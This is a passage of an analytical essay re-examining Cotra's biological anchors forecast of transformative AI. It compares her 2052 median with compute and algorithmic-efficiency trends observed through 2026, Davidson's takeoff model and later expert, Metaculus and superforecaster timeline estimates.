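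Some evidence suggests he was right about how readers would react. In the AI timelines survey that Ahuja and Schmidt cite, people named Cotra's report more often than any other outside influence. Alexander joked that a supposedly informal document looked formal at 169 pages and could sway millions of dollars in grants. People also tend to drop the caveats when they repeat the median. The CHAI researcher agreed that some communities deferred to Open Philanthropy a lot, but attributed this mainly to its reputation for good thinking and said that Yudkowsky's followers deferred to him in the same way.

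It is harder to say how much a weak argument should influence people when nobody has a better one. The CHAI researcher called forecasts based on computation a bad method, but better than any other available. Another commenter replied that even the clearest argument anyone has can be very unlikely to be right, and should then hardly change anyone's mind. The researcher accepted this in principle but thought Cotra's framework had a medium chance of being a good way to think about the problem, even if many of its details were wrong. Before 2020 most people had only vague impressions of when AI might arrive, so even a rough calculation could reasonably shift their views.

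Yudkowsky's alternative was to say "I don't know", but readers look for a number even when an author doesn't give one. In 2017 he bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 he tweeted that children conceived then might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Both were partly jokes, but a LessWrong commenter combined them into a median of 2028 to 2030 and compared it with Cotra's, although Yudkowsky had written no long report and his number had even fewer caveats.

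He has a good case that Cotra's caveats did not stop readers from misusing the median. This is a stronger argument against leading with a single year than against publishing the calculation. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to know how likely TAI was within 10 to 20 years, and "about a one-in-five chance that somebody can afford the training by 2036" would have come closer to answering that. Readers would also have been less likely to mistake it for a prediction that nothing much would happen before 2050.

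## What do the years since 2020 say about each reading?

Nobody had built TAI by October 2026, so no reading of the median has been decisively tested. Critics who now call Cotra's forecast wrong are mostly comparing it with newer forecasts, which may also be wrong. But people can already check the inputs to the affordability date.

### What would count against each reading

An early arrival would count against 2052 as a forecast, but not as an upper bound. If transformative AI arrived in 2031, that would count less against Cotra's whole distribution than against her median, since the distribution gave about a 10% chance of arrival by then. The result would still favour a rival forecaster who had said 50%, five times her probability.

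The bound is hard to refute just by waiting for a date to pass. If TAI hasn't arrived by the end of 2052, a defender can reply that there was only an even chance of the computation being affordable by then. The amount of computation developers have used is a better test. If a company completes a training run equivalent to 10^36 FLOP with 2020 methods, then has ten years to collect data and fix problems, and there is still no TAI, that would be strong evidence against the bound regardless of the year.

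Nobody can observe the affordability date directly, because nobody knows the training requirement. If a single large model turned out to be transformative, we would know that the requirement was no higher than the compute used to train it. If TAI came by a cheaper route, the requirement would remain unknown.

| Reading | TAI in 2031 from one large model | TAI in 2031 by a cheaper route | No TAI ten years after a run worth 10^36 FLOP |
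|---|---|---|---|
| Training affordable in about 2052 | Much too late | Not tested | Probably too early |
| Soft upper bound | Holds | Holds | In serious doubt |
| Forecast of arrival | Much too late | Much too late | Depends on the year |

### The projection for 2025

Cotra's starting values for 2025 imply that the largest training run would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The projection was close, considering that it was made five years ahead and the largest runs were growing several-fold a year.

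It was close partly because two errors cancelled. Cotra overestimated spending, expecting a $1 billion run, and underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy. In a comment on *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 revision of a later forecasting model, its author cites Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost only $400 million to train. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computation in 2024, so it could have paid for a much larger run. Cotra's definition of affordability depends on both what a developer could spend and what it would spend, and for 2025 willingness to spend was the tighter limit.

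Better algorithms, as well as more computation, help developers meet requirements that the forecast states in terms of 2020 methods. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year, as Epoch AI estimates, the gain over five years is 243-fold. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would then match one of about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. At the rates Cotra projected, developers would not have reached that level until about 2030.

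Computation is five years ahead of Cotra's schedule, but this has tested very little of her distribution of requirements. She gave only an 8% chance that this much computation would be enough for transformative AI (TAI). Developers have passed the median of the lifetime anchor, 10^28 FLOP, without producing TAI, but she had given that anchor a weight of only 5%.

Astral Codex Ten's retrospective of February 2026 goes further and treats the short-horizon anchor as ruled out too, because METR's tests show that AI systems already handle tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours. This seems premature, since Cotra's horizon is the length of the data points a model needs in training, which can be much shorter than the tasks it can do afterwards. The short-horizon anchor's median is 10^31 FLOP, about 80 times the largest training run within reach in 2025.

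### How fast effective computation has grown

In the same retrospective, Alexander attributes the missed date mostly to underestimated growth in effective compute, which forecasters often define as raw computation multiplied by algorithmic progress. He reports that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. He takes the 10.7-fold figure from John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model, which used Epoch AI's data. That figure combines 3.6-fold growth in raw computation with threefold growth in efficiency.

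The 10.7 figure is roughly in line with other estimates, but the forecast figure of 3.6 doesn't fit either model. Cotra's rates from 2025 on multiply to between 2.1 and 2.6 a year, depending on the anchor and on how fast spending doubles. *Takeoff speeds update*, which appears to be Crox's original, gives about 2.5 a year for Davidson's model, compared with about 12 in Epoch AI's data. Alexander may have mistakenly given the growth in raw computation as the forecast. If so, the forecasters' error was larger than he says.

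Cotra's projection of raw computation up to 2025 was close to what happened. She started from AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP in 2019 and projected 4 × 10^26 for 2025, or fourfold growth a year. But she expected growth to slow sharply after 2025, to less than twofold a year, once spending on the largest training runs reached what companies were willing to pay.

The larger error was in algorithms. Her halving times correspond to efficiency gains of 22% to 41% a year, while a threefold gain is 200%. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) brings together three estimates for language models:

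- Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves about fourfold a year.
- Gundlach and colleagues, working from the falling prices of open models, got about threefold.

Besides Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, Cotra knew of only one other paper that had tried to measure algorithmic progress. It was from 2013, and she did not examine it closely. Christiano, who knew its results, thought they were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra then adjusted the halving times upwards.

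That adjustment explains only about a quarter to a third of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude. If she had used Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time unchanged, she would have estimated a gain of about 1.7-fold a year, still far short of threefold. Alexander attributes the rest to differences between tasks, where rates of progress vary about tenfold. Researchers had already found most of the easy efficiency gains in image classification, while frontier models still had a lot of room to improve.

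The new figure could also be too low or too high. *Takeoff speeds update* mentions that transformers beat older designs by more at large scale than at small scale, which would make Epoch AI's estimate too low. But some measured gains come from tuning a particular model and may not carry over to the next one. Some critics think Epoch AI overestimates progress for reasons like this, and the update uses a rate of only 1.5-fold a year in its conservative scenario.

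### The ceiling on algorithmic progress

Alexander writes that correcting only Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought her forecast very close to current ones. A hand calculation supports him, provided it keeps her starting point for 2025 and her growth in spending and chips. If algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020, a requirement of 10^35 FLOP, roughly her median, becomes affordable in about 2033.

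By 2033, however, algorithms would have improved more than a millionfold since 2020. Cotra's spreadsheet caps the improvement at a thousandfold for the medium-horizon anchor and at 100,000-fold even for the evolution anchor. With the thousandfold cap in place, the faster rate barely moves the median, because the spreadsheet already includes nearly all of that improvement by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's check on the halving time is consistent with that small effect.

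Cotra's assumptions about how fast algorithms improve and how much they can improve in total both have to change. The rate has been measured, within limits. There is less evidence about the limit on total improvement, but at threefold a year, the thousandfold improvement she allowed for the whole century would take just over six years and would be reached around the end of 2026.

With Epoch AI's figures for everything and no ceilings, the calculation starts from 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2025:

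| Yearly growth in effective compute from 2025 | Year in which 10^35 FLOP is affordable |
|---|---|
| 10.7-fold | about 2031 |
| 5-fold | about 2033 |
| 2.4-fold, close to Cotra's rates | about 2041 |

The first row requires a run of about 8 × 10^29 FLOP, which would cost roughly $100 billion if chips keep getting about 35% more cost-effective each year. That is within Cotra's spending limit of 1% of GDP, but the power supply may not support it. *Takeoff speeds update* predicts that energy will become a serious obstacle at about 10^29 FLOP, and the supply of chips and data at about 10^30.

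Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that the trends in computation, investment, data, hardware and energy can all continue to 2030. The most credible reasons it gives for these trends to change are a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, shortages of chips or power, and AI systems taking over much of the research, which would speed them up. Even in the middle row of the table, the affordability date is almost 20 years before 2052.

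Fast growth also makes the choice of anchor less important while it lasts. At 10.7-fold growth a year, each extra order of magnitude in the requirement delays affordability by only about a year. The medians of the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors differ by a factor of ten million, which is a gap of about seven years at that rate and several decades at Cotra's rates. But growth could not stay this fast for seven more orders of magnitude after 2030, so her high anchors would still be reached much later than her low ones.

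*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* objects to Alexander's related claim that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and leave the sensible one in the middle. Its example is a government economist who tells the prime minister to expect 2.5% growth, with a 10% chance that Christ returns and ends all work and another 10% chance that aliens share their technology. The two extremes may cancel out, but the prime minister would still doubt the rest of the forecast. This is a fair reason to distrust how Cotra arrived at the middle value. It doesn't change the effect of compute growth, which brings forward the date for any compute requirement, however it was chosen.

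### Davidson's model and its rerun

In 2023, Open Philanthropy published Davidson's model, which replaces Cotra's single threshold for training a transformative model with a gradual one. Davidson asked how much effective compute it takes to train AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and how much more it takes to reach 100%. His best guess was that reaching 100% takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as reaching 20%.

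The steps in between matter because, in the simulation, partly capable systems attract more investment and do some of the research on chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster as automation advances. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's own summary, says that modelling this AI labour shortens timelines. According to Alexander, adding it moved the median from 2053 to 2043. *Takeoff speeds update* gives 2040 for the original interactive version.

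The model includes almost no delay between having enough computation and transformative AI arriving. A task counts as automated if organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work for AI and could do so within a year. New chips take a year to enter production, but *Takeoff speeds update* notes that there is no delay for training or deploying AI systems. New algorithms are, in effect, used immediately. The model's date is therefore closer to Cotra's affordability date than to a forecast of when AI transforms the economy, although it already accounts for AI's contribution to research.

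Alexander's account is that Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into this model and got 2030. The update shows that the growth rates did only part of the work:

| Change to Davidson's model | AI can do all economic tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The headline date of about 2030 is an average over scenarios that allow for slower growth in computation and algorithms. The dates in these scenarios range from 2026 to 2035.

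The second change lowers the training requirement from 10^36 effective FLOP to 2 × 10^32. The update works forwards from existing systems. It estimates that the best models of late 2024 took about 10^27 effective FLOP and could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, then uses Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective FLOP. The evidence for 2.5% is suggestive at best. In one set of research-engineering tests, METR found that AI systems matched people who had worked for about four hours, but people improved much more than the AI when given more time. The update acknowledges that a true figure of 0.25% or 15% would change the result substantially.

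This weakens Alexander's conclusion that Cotra's premises were right and one badly estimated parameter made the result wrong. With better growth rates and the old requirement, Davidson's model gives late 2034, well before 2040. The last few years of the shift to an earlier date come from replacing the biological estimate of the requirement with a guess about what current systems can do.

### A bound that was loose by mistake

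If TAI arrives in the early 2030s, 2052 will have held as an upper bound, but how much credit the bound deserves will depend on why TAI came so much earlier.

Cotra and Karnofsky expected the upper bound to be loose because a cheaper route might succeed first. In that case, TAI would arrive before 2052 even if the large model stayed unaffordable until then. But under Cotra's own median compute requirement, the large model itself now looks affordable in the early 2030s. About 20 years of the bound's apparent looseness came from underestimating how fast algorithms would improve and budgets would grow.

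An error of this kind could have gone the other way, so it does not provide a safety margin. If progress in algorithms had been slower than Cotra assumed and chip prices had stopped falling, the affordability date would have been later than 2052, and that year would have been too early to serve as a bound. Different economic assumptions can move the date a long way. The superforecasters' inputs, for example, produced a median of about 2090.

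Anyone who accepts the argument for the bound should therefore apply it to the corrected date. If a run of 10^35 FLOP becomes affordable in 2033 and the lag is at most ten years, the soft bound moves from the 2050s or 2060s to the early 2040s. The new bound is more informative and easier to refute. If TAI had not arrived by 2045, that would not count against the original forecast, but it would be strong evidence against at least one of the argument and the new inputs.

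The corrected bound still depends on growth that nobody has observed. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* notes that Cotra considered her price forecasts unreliable after 2040. If investment collapses in 2028 and the remaining requirement is large, the bound again depends on prices after 2040.

Alexander also credits Yudkowsky with predicting that AI would come before 2050, although Yudkowsky hadn't expected it to come this way. Yudkowsky argued that three decades are long enough to find a better paradigm. If so, either deep learning leads to AI soon or something replaces it, and AI comes early in both cases. Alexander thinks the first is happening now. If he is right, recent progress hasn't tested whether researchers would in time have found a method that needs less compute.

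### Why the spread was too narrow

Alexander notes that Cotra's forecast, though very wide, gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had identified one cause about two years after the report came out. In a criticism quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that the model was overconfident because it treated core variables such as the halving times of prices and algorithms as "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time". He also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data than she did.

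The effect is easy to see with invented weights. Suppose that in 2020 somebody had given an 80% chance to Cotra's rates, which make the computation affordable by 2031 with a probability of about 10%, and a 20% chance to the rates that Epoch AI later measured, which raise that probability to about 50%:

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%

The early tail almost doubles, although the forecaster still thinks Cotra's rates are much more likely. Allowing for slower growth in the same way would have lengthened the late tail, and the median might hardly have moved.

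Uncertainty about a growth rate matters more than it appears to because the error compounds. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* calculates that if five independent factors are each wrong by about a factor of two, their product will typically be wrong by less than a factor of five. Mistaking threefold yearly progress for 1.3-fold also produces an error of about a factor of two in the first year, but the error exceeds a factor of 4,000 after ten years.

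Cotra's conservative and aggressive versions only partly substituted for a formal sensitivity analysis. Alexander thinks an analysis with a distribution for every input might have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress. That analysis would have had to vary the ceiling on algorithmic progress as well as its rate.

The forecast included no uncertainty about three of its four main inputs, so it was bound to be too confident about when the computation would become affordable. Cotra informally widened her own distribution, but she still made a large revision two years later. This overconfidence is stronger evidence against reading 2052 as a central estimate than a single early arrival would be, since one early arrival could be bad luck.

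### Current forecasts and Karnofsky's early limit

Karnofsky could sympathise with probabilities of up to 50% for TAI by 2036. Many forecasters have since given higher probabilities, including Karnofsky himself, who by 2025 thought TAI was more likely than not to arrive by about 2031.

Alexander says the current discussion is about dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that later dates come mostly from people who expect the present paradigm to fail. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, are near the early end, with medians around the end of the decade for an AI that could replace all of a leading company's programmers. In July 2026, the median on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032, from about 1,900 forecasters.

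The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition of AGI is demanding, since AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The experts gave that a median chance of 80%, so their unconditional probability of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40% (half of 80%), and their unconditional median is later than 2050.

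| Forecast | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | AI that can replace a company's programmers | around the end of the decade |
| *Takeoff speeds update*, 2025 | AI can do all economic tasks | about 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Experts, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

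None of these events is Cotra's TAI, so Barnett's objection to treating AGI and TAI as equivalent applies. An automated programmer could exist years before TAI. But the Institute's experts have in mind something at least as capable as the virtual worker whose training cost Cotra tried to estimate, and their date is close to her original median.

The panel gave the later forecasts in April and May 2026, after most of the progress described here, so they are not simply out of date. But the Institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that, judging by recent benchmark results, it thinks the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The superforecasters in its 2022 tournament also forecast the size of training runs poorly. These are reasons against relying on the late dates, but they don't show that the early dates are right.

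The AI Futures forecasts also differ from Cotra's in how they get from compute to an arrival date. Cotra estimated the compute requirement from the brain, while the AI Futures model extrapolates METR's time horizons, the length of task that AI systems can complete, to estimate how much effective compute an automated programmer would need. In April 2026 the group estimated that these horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. The model then simulates how much faster AI research goes once AI does the programming, and later once it also helps choose the experiments. According to Alexander, the team guessed that serious self-improvement would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months.

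METR's trend accounts for the lag, which Cotra's method could not do. METR tests finished systems, whose developers have already found the data, built the training environments and solved the technical problems. If the trend continues, a forecast based on it includes those delays. But the trend comes mostly from software tasks with clear answers, and the delays could be longer for work that takes months to judge.

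Karnofsky's limit failed within a few years as a prediction of what forecasters would come to believe. He had meant it as a judgement of what the evidence available in 2021 could support, and part of that evidence has changed. He doubted that enough computation for training on long tasks would be affordable by 2036, but with the corrected inputs the medium-horizon anchor can be reached by then even if growth slows to fivefold a year. The time needed to collect data and build environments is still a reason for some caution. The lack of a completely different approach is no longer a strong reason for a low probability, because most of today's early forecasts don't rely on one.
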